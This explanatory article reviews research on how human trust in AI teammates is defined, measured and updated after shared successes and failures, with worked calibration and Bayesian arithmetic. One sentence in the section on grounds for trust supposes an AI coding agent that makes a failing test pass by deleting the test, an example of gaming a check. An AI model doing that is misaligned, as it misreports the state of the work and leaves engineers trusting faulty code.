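# How shared successes and failures change human trust in AI teammates

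## What does it mean to trust an AI teammate?

Engineers and psychologists have studied people's trust in machines since the 1970s, in settings such as aircraft cockpits, ships' bridges and process plants, where operators have to decide when to leave an automatic system alone and when to step in. People now face the same decision when they work for weeks or months alongside AI systems that write code, draft documents or search scientific data. As they see joint tasks succeed and fail, they adjust how far they trust the system. That experience might bring their trust into line with how often the AI is right, or it might just teach them to stop checking. The difference matters wherever an organisation relies on a person to catch an AI's mistakes.

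People use the word "trust" for several different beliefs. Suppose a software engineer works with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs without step-by-step direction, and together they have shipped twenty changes, none of which caused a fault. That record might entitle her to believe that the agent writes correct code, or only that it writes correct code for small changes to a web form, if that is what the twenty were. It might entitle her to believe no more than that the two of them, with her reviews and the company's tests, tend to release working software. Which of these she believes matters a good deal if the next change touches the payment system.

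### Trust, reliance and reliability

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability. The chapter on AI teammates in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) starts from the same definition. Uncertainty is essential to trust because, as Tielman, Bailey and colleagues point out in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (2026), someone with perfect knowledge of a partner can act on that knowledge and doesn't need trust.

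*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives an older definition, from research on people in organisations. It defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. The two definitions describe different stages of the same process. A person forms an expectation, weighs it against what could go wrong, and is then willing or unwilling to take the risk. The engineer might have the same opinion of her agent on Monday and Tuesday, yet be willing to merge its code unread only on Monday, when nothing important depends on it. It would be odd to say that her trust fell overnight, which is a good reason to reserve the word "trust" for the expectation.

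Reliance is what a person does with the AI, such as accepting its answer or delegating a task to it. Lee and See connect trust to reliance with a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent people from relying on a system they trust. An operator can trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it isn't worth the effort. People can also rely on something they don't fully trust, as when an engineer with a deadline in an hour merges code she has doubts about. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he doesn't trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. This cooperation looks like trust from the outside, which is one reason researchers use questionnaires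 as well as behavioural measures.

Finally, reliability is a fact about the AI, namely how often it is right on a given kind of task. A coding agent's reliability varies with the kind of task, just as a doctor's success rate differs between sprained ankles and brain surgery.

### What the expectation rests on

Mayer and colleagues give three reasons to expect good things from a partner. Ability is the set of skills that lets the partner get things done in a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the partner seems to want to do good to the trusting person, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is the perception that the partner sticks to principles the trusting person finds acceptable. A partner can have any of these without the others. In their example of a mentor, a brilliant and honest manager with no particular attachment to a junior employee may be the wrong person to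 tell about a mistake, and a kind manager who doesn't understand the company could seriously harm the employee's career.

Mayer and colleagues deliberately leave predictability off the list because someone can be predictable without being trusted. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict his reaction, but they won't bring him any.

Ability carries over easily to machines as a ground for trust. The other two grounds are harder to apply because, as Lee and See observe, automation has no intentions of its own. They therefore recast the grounds as performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that). In *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) explain that this scheme attributes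 benevolence to the machine's designer instead of the machine. On that reading, an engineer who feels that her agent "means well" holds a belief about the company that designed it. Tielman and colleagues consider it an open question whether people can separate trust in an AI from trust in the humans behind it.

The recasting fits an autopilot better than a system that plans its own steps. Whether or not a coding agent has intentions, being competent is different from pursuing the right goal. An agent that gets a failing test to pass by deleting the test has shown ability but pursued the wrong goal. Twenty clean releases are evidence about performance, and the engineer can only infer process or purpose from them. Lee and See think people make such inferences all the time, and they report evidence that trust based on a single ground tends to be fragile.

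### Calibrated trust

A person can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Calibrated trust in an AI teammate matches its reliability on each task, not just on average. If the engineer trusts her agent too little on web forms and too much on payments, the errors can cancel out in the average even though her trust is wrong for both tasks.

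Lee and See use three terms to describe how closely trust follows a system's capability. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts an agent that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions of a system rather than to the whole system. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, for instance when the situation shifts to one the system handles badly.

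The terms misuse and disuse of automation go back to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor automation poorly and make biased decisions. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms. If designers ignore how rare a fault is when they set an alarm's sensitivity, most of its alarms will be false, and operators will start ignoring them. Their third term, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating a job without due regard for how the people left in it will perform.

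Research on AI has adapted misuse and disuse into overreliance and underreliance, which are usually defined more narrowly. Overreliance is accepting the AI's work when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. These definitions apply to single decisions, so even a person with perfectly calibrated trust will sometimes overrely or underrely. If an agent gets 98 of every 100 small changes right and an engineer merges all of them unread, she accepts two bad ones. Whether that was foolish depends on how much effort checking would have taken and what the two bad changes break.

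A person with calibrated trust still has to decide how much to rely on an AI. The National Academies committee, drawing on work by Chiou and Lee, notes that it can make sense to rely on an AI that does a task worse than the person would, if this frees the person for something more important. Calibration also makes no difference to results when the person and the AI do well and badly on the same cases. An engineer who overlooks exactly the kinds of bug that her agent writes gains little from knowing how many there are.

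### What makes an AI a teammate

McGrath and colleagues, building on criteria from O'Neill and colleagues, say an AI counts as a teammate only if at least one human and one autonomous machine agent pursue a shared objective, depend on each other to reach it and bring complementary capabilities. They add that the two must work together more than once and respond to each other's input over time. In one of their examples, radio telescope monitoring, software cleans the data and flags anomalies while people supply the context that helps identify common causes. The National Academies committee adds that team members don't fully control one another. The coding agent meets most of these criteria. It decides for itself which files to open and which tests to run, and it depends on the engineer to say what is worth building.

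The shared objective is the least certain part. The committee warns against assuming it, since goals can diverge in fast-changing situations. An AI that acts on more information than its human partner can see may seem to be pursuing a different goal, and lose trust even while performing well.

Interdependence is the degree to which each partner needs the other to get the job done. *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams* describes a 2024 experiment by Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues that tested whether interdependence affects trust. Eighty people searched a simulated disaster area for victims with a virtual agent named RescueBot, under one of four arrangements with different interdependence. Three times, RescueBot forecast the rain and advised whether to take shelter. Its advice was right, then wrong (with an apology), then right again, and participants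 rated their trust on a five-point scale after each round.

| Arrangement | Who could do what | Mean trust after each round | Correlation of trust with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | Both could do everything alone | 3.91, 3.24, 3.69 | 0.42 |
| Complementary independence | RescueBot cleared obstacles, the human rescued victims | 3.87, 3.31, 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Optional interdependence | Both could act alone, but joint action was four times faster | 4.19, 3.13, 3.53 | 0.60 |
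| Required interdependence | Every removal and rescue took both of them | 4.14, 3.01, 3.73 | 0.69 |

Where people acted jointly with RescueBot, their trust fell further after the bad forecast and ended significantly below where it had started. It also followed the agent's accuracy more closely, which Verhagen and colleagues interpret as better calibration. This gives some support to the idea that working closely with an AI teaches people what it can do, but the evidence is limited. The closer match was a correlation, and a person's trust can rise and fall with accuracy while staying far too high throughout. Accuracy was also a running tally of at most three forecasts, so it stood at 100% after the first. Acting jointly changed how much people trusted the agent but had no detectable effect on how often they followed its advice.

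### The dispute over the word

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 empirical studies and argues that collaboration will improve if people come to see AI as "a genuine teammate" rather than a tool.

Others think calling AI a "teammate" is harmful. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI* published as *Hitting the Books*, objects that human teammates are very different from computers and worries that the metaphor will mislead users. He prefers "tele-bots", which suggests devices under human control. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, in SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, warns that people who treat robots as peers get emotionally attached to them, expect them to bear responsibility and misjudge what they are for. Sarkar (2023) objects on moral grounds that talk of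 "collaboration" with AI takes credit away from the often exploited human workers behind it. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the tool-or-teammate debate unproductive and propose "sidekick".

An experiment can test Robert's worry about responsibility. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 31% of whom said that their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate. The managers then reviewed identical documents containing planted errors, labelled as the work of an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference. But 23% of the managers worked in organisations that already list AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts, and in that group the "AI employee" label, compared with "AI tool", cut the share of errors they caught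 by 7 percentage points, or about 16%. They also asked for additional review more often, and assigned less of the accountability to themselves and more to the AI. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* relays how people talk about errors in one such workplace, where the agent is called Kevin: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so the label itself probably caused the drop within that group. It is less clear why it had no detectable effect elsewhere, because firms with AI on the chart also tend to be larger and keener on AI. An older experiment that Lee and See describe suggests a mechanism. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. Both were in fact the same controller. Participants'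 trust was more closely tied to their decision to delegate when they thought they were dealing with a machine. One explanation is that people feel the final responsibility is theirs when they work with a machine, but feel they share it when they work with a person. Calling software an employee may weaken that sense of responsibility even though nobody else takes it on.

"Teammate" can still describe a way of working in which a person and an AI share an objective and depend on each other, and the AI takes some initiative. Used this way, the word implies nothing about loyalty or blame.

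### The team's result and the AI's own work

Working as a team creates a problem that a person using a simple tool mostly avoids. The joint outcome, meaning whether the team as a whole succeeded, doesn't reliably show whether the AI's own contribution was correct. A release can succeed even though the agent wrote a serious bug, because the engineer fixed it in review or no customer has run that code yet. A release can also fail when the agent's code is flawless, because somebody misconfigured a server.

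The engineer has therefore seen twenty joint outcomes, but she knows whether the agent was right only on the changes she checked. If she read all twenty closely and kept track of what she had to fix, she also has twenty observations of the agent's own work. If she stopped reading after the seventh change, she has only seven such observations.

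## How is trust in an AI teammate measured?

Researchers measure trust in an AI teammate partly by asking people how much they trust it, with a questionnaire at the end of a study or a quick rating after each decision. They also watch whether people accept, check, reject or override the AI's work. These methods can give quite different results for the same person, so a claim that trust rose, fell or matched the AI's reliability depends a good deal on which method the researchers used.

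### Questionnaires

Researchers usually measure trust in AI with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on the subject use them. The most popular questionnaire is a list of twelve statements that first appeared in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) and then in a journal in 2000. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable".

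Jian and colleagues based the statements in their trust scale on how people judged the meanings of words. In one study, 120 people rated how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust. In another, 30 people judged the similarity of pairs drawn from 30 of those words, and Jian and colleagues turned clusters of similar words into statements. For example, "The system is reliable" represents a cluster that includes honesty, promise, friendship and love. The participants did not operate a machine in these studies. Jian and colleagues said that the scale still needed validating, for instance by checking that trust ratings and use of a system both fall as the system gets worse.

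Later tests of Jian and colleagues' twelve-item trust scale have been fairly favourable, with reservations. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people videos of a self-driving car and a chatbot, one working well and the other failing. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the ratings much better than the single score Jian and colleagues had proposed. An engineer can be confident in her agent's web forms and still be wary of what it might do to a database, and averaging all twelve answers would hide this. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) found the same two groups of statements, but they warn that the split might only reflect the negative wording of some statements. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found evidence that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings.

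McGrath and colleagues also found that trust scores were higher for AI systems that performed better or acted more fairly, and that the scores predicted whether people said they would use the system. But their participants only read short descriptions of an AI, and Scharowski's only watched videos. Neither study tested whether the scores predict what people do after working with an AI.

Timing is a bigger problem for research on shared successes and failures. Rating twelve statements interrupts the work, so researchers usually present them once, at the end of a task or block. A single score at the end can't show how a particular failure partway through changed trust. McGrath and colleagues offer a three-statement version for repeated use ("confident", "reliable", "I can trust"). Scores from either version can't be compared directly with an agent's reliability. If an agent is right 80% of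 the time, a trust score of 5.5 out of 7 doesn't show whether people trust it too much or too little.

### Ratings after every trial

To track changes in trust, researchers ask for a rating after each round, as Verhagen and colleagues did after each of RescueBot's three forecasts. Many use a slider. In *A race to belief* (2025), participants read short scenarios and set a slider between 0 (complete preference for an AI) and 100 (complete preference for a human). The software also recorded their reaction times. Because the slider measures relative preference, a shift towards 100 could mean less trust in the AI or more trust in people.

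A single question is quick to answer but captures only part of a complex attitude like trust. Asking it often may also change the behaviour being studied, because an engineer who has to rate her agent after every merge will probably read the next one more carefully. If her rating stays the same after a failure, the reason is unclear, since she may not have been surprised or may not have bothered to move the slider.

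A rating says more about calibration if it has the same unit as reliability. The researcher can ask, "How many of the next 100 answers of this kind will be right?" and compute, for each kind of task:

calibration error = | expected accuracy − actual accuracy |

If the engineer expects her agent to be right 80% of the time on every task, but it is right 95% of the time on web forms and 65% of the time on payments, her calibration error is 15 percentage points on each. If the two tasks are equally common, the agent is right 80% of the time overall, so a question about the agent in general would show no error. Without the absolute value, the sign of each error shows that she trusts the agent too little on web forms and too much on payments.

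Comparing a person's trust with an AI's actual accuracy requires knowing that accuracy. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that makes a similar comparison during use. It computes the gap between a trustworthiness score for the machine and an estimate of the person's trust, and displays warnings based on that gap. The result can be accurate only if the trustworthiness score is. The trial had 15 participants.

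### Behaviour

Most behavioural studies of AI advice use the judge-advisor paradigm, in which the AI recommends an answer and the person makes the final decision. In the two-step version, the person commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses two common scores. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopted the AI's answer. According to the paper, cases without initial disagreement don't clearly show reliance. For example, if an engineer would have written the same line of code herself, her accepting the AI's line reveals little about trust.

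Neither score takes account of whether the AI was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that did take account of it, and found that they still used a patchwork of measures. The simplest are two conditional probabilities:

overreliance = P(accept | AI wrong)

underreliance = P(reject | AI right)

The vertical bar means "given that", so overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person accepts. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 items, and a user accepts 90 answers, of which 76 are right and 14 are wrong. She rejects 4 of the 80 right answers, so her underreliance is 4/80, or 5%. Her overreliance is 14/20, or 70%. The table compares her with two other people who also accept 90 answers.

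| Who | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overall acceptance | Underreliance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user in the example | 76 | 14 | 90% | 5% | 70% |
| Someone who accepts 90 at random | 72 | 18 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Someone who rejects only wrong answers | 80 | 10 | 90% | 0% | 50% |

Users who accept 90% of an AI's answers can therefore differ widely in how well they spot errors. The user does better than chance, but even if she corrects all six wrong answers she rejects, the team gets 82 answers right, compared with 80 for the AI alone.

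Her initial answers would show how much harm the AI's advice did. Suppose she started with the right answer on 12 of the 20 items the AI got wrong, and kept it on 6. She then gave up a right answer on 6 items, and would have been wrong without the AI on the other 8 where she accepted its error. *Explain To Decide* (2023) defines two measures that use initial answers. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong, which here is 6 out of 12, or 50%. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong adopted the AI's right answer.

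Acceptance also looks the same whether the engineer tested a change for an hour or merged it unread. To measure checking, researchers have to log what people do before they decide. *CRiDiT* records whether people query the system further, and *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) pairs questionnaire items with logs of actions such as copying and pasting. Logs from ordinary use can still miss checking that the user does elsewhere. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes that a record of a conversation contains what the user typed next but mostly leaves out what she believed and what she later decided.

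The formulas are hardest to apply to agents like the engineer's. She can keep half of a change and rewrite the rest, which is neither accepting nor rejecting it, and there may be no single right answer to compare it with. Good agents also make too few errors to measure overreliance precisely. If an agent gets 98 of 100 items right, there are only two errors, so measured overreliance can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Experimenters can plant more errors, but participants are then working with a less reliable AI than they'd use at work.

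### Why reported trust and behaviour come apart

A trust rating usually describes the AI in general, but a decision to rely on the AI concerns one answer on one occasion. That decision also depends on how sure the person is of her own answer, and on circumstances such as a deadline. So even an honest and accurate rating may not predict what someone will do.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured both trust and reliance. Participants made an approval decision before and after talking to a conversational AI, and rated several dimensions of their trust in it. Depending on the version of the AI, 38–44% of them switched from approval to rejection. Of these dimensions, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and only weakly (standardised coefficient 0.21). The coefficient for participants' prior opinions was 0.48.

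People sometimes rely more on a source they trust less. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were sceptical of AI, citing made-up facts and weak mathematics, yet relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but turned to them less, partly because of social barriers. In an experiment by Georganta and Ulfert (2024), *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, 127 people imagined that a new data analyst was joining their team. They rated an AI analyst as less trustworthy than a human one and reported less emotional trust in it, but their choices about working with the analyst did not differ. Those choices were hypothetical, so they are weak evidence about behaviour.

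According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by how often people follow the AI. A paper can therefore report better calibrated trust without asking anyone about trust. Some behavioural measures don't involve the AI's accuracy. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants could send an AI up to 100 points, which the experimenters tripled, and the AI decided how many to return. This tests whether people expect the AI to share, which is closer to trust in its benevolence than in its ability.

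### Experts choosing when to delegate

People can rely on an AI by letting it act before they know what it will do, or by adopting its answer once they have seen it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed both in the same people. They ran two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before playing, each team drafted two AI agents from a pool of 16, knowing only their nicknames and what the agents had done in earlier rounds.

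Some questions went to whichever player, human or AI, buzzed in first, and a wrong answer barred the whole team from that question. Teams could mute an AI beforehand, so leaving it unmuted meant delegating to it without seeing its answer. One agent interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent. Muted agents still made suggestions in the other part of the game, so a team that doubted an agent's timing could still use its knowledge.

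An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on. They judge 73% of muting decisions to have come too late, but their benchmark is a policy with perfect foresight. A team that waits for evidence before muting an agent will nearly always look late by that standard.

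In the other part of the game, teams agreed on an answer, saw the two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Their initial answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, compared with 59.4% for an AI picked at random. Gor and colleagues reported underreliance of 3.9% and overreliance of 1.7%.

Those figures aren't comparable with the 70% in the example above because Gor and colleagues count overreliance only when a team abandons a right answer of its own. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in it, and it adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. When a team with no right answer of its own accepted a wrong one from the AI, Gor and colleagues didn't count it as overreliance, but P(accept | AI wrong) would include it. Their narrower definition is arguably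 fairer to the players, since taking the AI's answer was sensible for a team with nothing better to offer, but it doesn't measure how many of the AI's errors teams accept.

Despite the low average, teams failed to switch in 64.5% of the 31 cases where one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other had the right one.

Gor and colleagues inferred teams' beliefs about the agents from the draft rather than asking for trust ratings. At the in-person tournament, the order in which teams valued the agents correlated at 0.76 with the points the agents earned. Online, the correlation was 0.57, which wasn't statistically significant with only eight agents. Draft picks can show whether teams ranked the agents roughly correctly, but not whether they expected too much of all of them.

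### Testbeds and real work

Quiz games are one of many testbeds, controlled tasks in which researchers can observe a team and score its results. Games, aviation, military operations, emergency response and healthcare are among the most common settings in the 104 studies that Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed. Many testbeds simulate the AI instead of using a working one. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person plays the AI, and other studies use scripted answers. Seven of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review simulated the AI in some way.

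Simulation lets researchers decide exactly when the AI fails, and having a hidden person play the AI lets them study a teammate that nobody can build yet. But that person tends to make human mistakes. Someone playing a coding agent would probably misread an instruction in a way a colleague would recognise, whereas a real agent might make up a software library. Learning to spot the first kind of error may not help participants spot the second.

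Many tasks are also very short. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants watched moving dots for one second, saw an AI's guess about which colour had the most dots, and repeated this 50 times. The median participant finished in about nine minutes, and the bonus was at most 50 cents. Raees and Papangelis note that research has mostly measured reliance in one-off interactions, and 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices.

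Short tasks are good for isolating causes. If researchers randomly assign people to see the AI fail or succeed, and know the right answer every time, they can attribute a difference in the next rating or decision to what people saw. Short tasks therefore provide decent evidence about whether trust rises or falls after an outcome, and about what people can learn when the results are clear.

Laboratory experiments are much weaker evidence about how much people trust or check an AI after months of work, and their results could be biased in either direction. Instant feedback on every item should make calibration easier than it is for an engineer who learns weeks later, or never, that a change was faulty. But participants earning a cent per answer have little reason to check carefully, and Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people overrely less when a correct answer is worth more to them.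 Overreliance could therefore be higher in the laboratory than among professionals with something to lose.

The quiz tournament improves on the usual design by using expert players, real AI agents and a contest the players cared about. When the two AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds, although the question themes also changed between rounds. Sessions lasted only about two hours, and Gor and colleagues say they can't tell whether longer collaboration would improve people's judgement of an AI or make them overconfident after a run of good experiences.

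## How much should one success or failure change trust, and how much does it?

Researchers need to know how much someone's trust should have changed before they can judge whether it rose too slowly or fell too far. They can use probability theory to calculate this for the simplest case, where the AI is either right or wrong each time and the person always finds out which.

### An ideal learner

Suppose the engineer starts out expecting her coding agent to get a share p0 of small changes right, and holds that expectation with a weight S. After she has seen some successes and failures, her expectation should be:

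new expectation = (S × p0 + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

The weight S works like a number of imaginary past observations. With p0 = 0.7 and S = 10, the engineer reasons as if she had already watched the agent make ten changes and get seven right. If it now gets ten real changes right in a row, her expectation rises to (7 + 10) / 20, or 0.85. The same ten successes would raise it to 0.95 if S were 2, but only to 0.73 if S were 100. Any of these weights can be rational. A large S makes sense if her colleagues have used the same agent on similar code for a year, and a small one if her only information is an advertisement.

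Few people could say what their S is, so Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) inferred it in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They asked participants what they would expect of an AI if its next answer were right, and what they would expect if it were wrong. Under the rule, the gap between the two replies is 1/(S + 1). Someone who replies 0.727 for a success and 0.636 for a failure has a gap of 0.091, and therefore an S of 10.

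Now take the engineer at 0.85. An eleventh success would raise her expectation to 18/21, or 0.857. A failure would instead cut it to 17/21, or 0.810. The failure moves her almost six times as far as the success would, and she is still an ideal learner. If her current expectation is p and N is the total weight behind it (S plus everything she has seen), a success raises p by (1 − p)/(N + 1) and a failure lowers it by p/(N + 1). So:

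fall after a failure / rise after a success = p / (1 − p)

A failure counts 5.7 times as much as a success at p = 0.85 and 49 times as much at p = 0.98. At p = 0.5 they count equally, and below that a success counts for more.

The engineer's reactions have to be unequal because she expects far more successes than failures. If the agent is right 85% of the time, she can expect about 17 successes and 3 failures in the next 20 changes. Seventeen small rises then roughly cancel three large falls (17 × 0.15 = 3 × 0.85), and her expectation ends up about where it started, as it should, because the agent has performed as she predicted. If she reacted equally to successes and failures, her expectation would drift upwards for no reason. A larger reaction to failure is therefore a bias only when the fall is too large relative to the rise, given what the person expected beforehand.

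### How little a clean record proves

The engineer's agent has made twenty changes without causing a fault. Suppose she checked all twenty and every one was correct. How bad could the agent still be?

If it fails at a constant rate f, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives the usual 95% upper bound:

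upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 50 successes the bound is about 5.8%. An agent with that error rate, about one wrong change in seventeen, would still produce 50 clean changes in a row one time in twenty.

| Correct changes in a row | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Ideal learner's expected failure rate (p0 = 0.7, S = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 10.0% |
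| 50 | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of successes gives nearly the same bound for any reasonably long record, so she would need about 3,000 correct changes in a row to lower it to 0.1%.

People can therefore recognize a bad agent quite well from personal experience, but they are very poor at telling a good agent from an excellent one. An agent that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of getting through 50 changes without an error, and one that is right 99.5% of the time has a 78% chance. An engineer who has seen 50 clean changes can't be very confident which of the two she has. She probably doesn't need to know for the layout of a web form, but for payments the difference between one error in 50 and one in 200 could be most of what matters.

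### When a track record goes stale

This arithmetic holds only if the tasks are of the same kind, the same model does them all, and the person sees the true outcome every time. Work with a coding agent regularly breaks all three conditions.

If the engineer moves from web forms to payments, her clean record is at best weak evidence about the new task, but people carry expectations over. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 people used one simulated AI to spot grammar errors, plan a day trip and answer questions about pictures, in varying order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants whose expectations were 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with expectations about 3 to 4 points higher. The lower figure comes from an analysis that accounts for some people being more optimistic than others throughout.

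Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as a departure from the ideal because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. Participants couldn't have known that the experimenters had fixed the AI's accuracy on each task separately, and an AI that does badly at one task may well do badly at others. A sensible learner would probably let the old task influence p0 for the new one, but with a small S, so that a few outcomes on the new task could outweigh it.

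The engineer should treat a new model version the same way. If she starts with an expectation of 0.7 and S = 10, twenty correct changes raise it to 0.90 with a total weight of 30, and a failure would then lower it only to 0.87. Suppose the agent's developer now replaces the underlying model, and she decides that the old record is worth only five observations of the new one. Her expectation is still 0.90, but a single failure now lowers it to 0.75. She could also let the record fade continuously by multiplying the old counts by 0.9 before adding each new outcome. The record then never weighs more than ten observations. This lets her notice a decline quickly, but no run of successes can make her confident that failures are rarer than 1 in 100.

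One failure can justify a large loss of trust if it suggests that the agent has changed. Say the engineer thinks there is a 95% chance that the new version is sound and right 98% of the time, and a 5% chance that it has a serious defect and is right only half the time. Overall, she expects it to be right 95.6% of the time. If the new version's first change fails, the chance that it is sound drops to 43%, because a defective version is much more likely to fail, and her expectation drops to 71%. A success would have raised it only to 96.7%. The fall is about 22 times the rise, which is again p/(1 − p). That ratio would be the same if both shifts were smaller, so a large drop isn't in itself an overreaction.

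The condition that people see true outcomes is the easiest to break without noticing, because people can mistake a faulty change they merged without reading for a success. Suppose only a quarter of the agent's faulty changes cause a visible problem. Fifty releases without a visible problem then put an upper bound of 5.8% on the rate of visible problems, but the rate of faulty changes could be four times as high, about 23%.

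### Rare failures and sharp falls

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes John Lee and Neville Moray's classic experiment, published in 1992, on how trust actually changes. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump failed to respond accurately on trial 26 and again on trial 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

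A large drop looks excessive compared with the simple rule, which assumes that a pump's reliability never changes. Under that rule, a learner who began at 0.7 with S = 10 would have reached 0.914 after 25 trials without a fault, and dropped only to 0.889 after the fault on trial 26. But pumps can break, so an operator who sees one misbehave after 25 good trials has reason to suspect that it will misbehave on the next trial too, much like the engineer who suspects a botched update. The experiment shows clearly that one failure can undo the trust built by many successes, but it is much weaker evidence that people were wrong to react that way.

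Lee and Moray summarised the ratings in an equation that predicts trust from its value on the previous trial, the plant's output and the presence of a fault. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) reports, with Moray as its source, that going back two or more trials did not improve the equation's fit. Even an ideal learner can discard the history, because her current expectation and its weight already contain everything she needs, so this result needn't mean that the operators had short memories. And since each trial's trust feeds into the next, a single fault can depress trust for a while. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of faults spread over several trials.

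In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) varied how much good experience people had with an automated aid before it failed. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, the aid offered a diagnosis and, if the student confirmed it, carried out the repair. The aid diagnosed five faults correctly for half of the groups and twenty for the other half, then made a critical wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. In each half, one group also received a wrong diagnosis at the start.

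Manzey and colleagues explain trust with two feedback loops. In the positive loop, good advice raises trust and people check less, which seems justified as long as nothing goes wrong. Failures drive a negative loop, whose effects turned out to be stronger. Yang and colleagues recount that trust fell sharply after the aid failed. Here too, an ideal learner would have reacted more to a failure than to a success. If the learner started at 0.7 with S = 10 and saw twenty correct diagnoses, its trust would be 0.90, and a failure should then change that trust nine times as much as a success.

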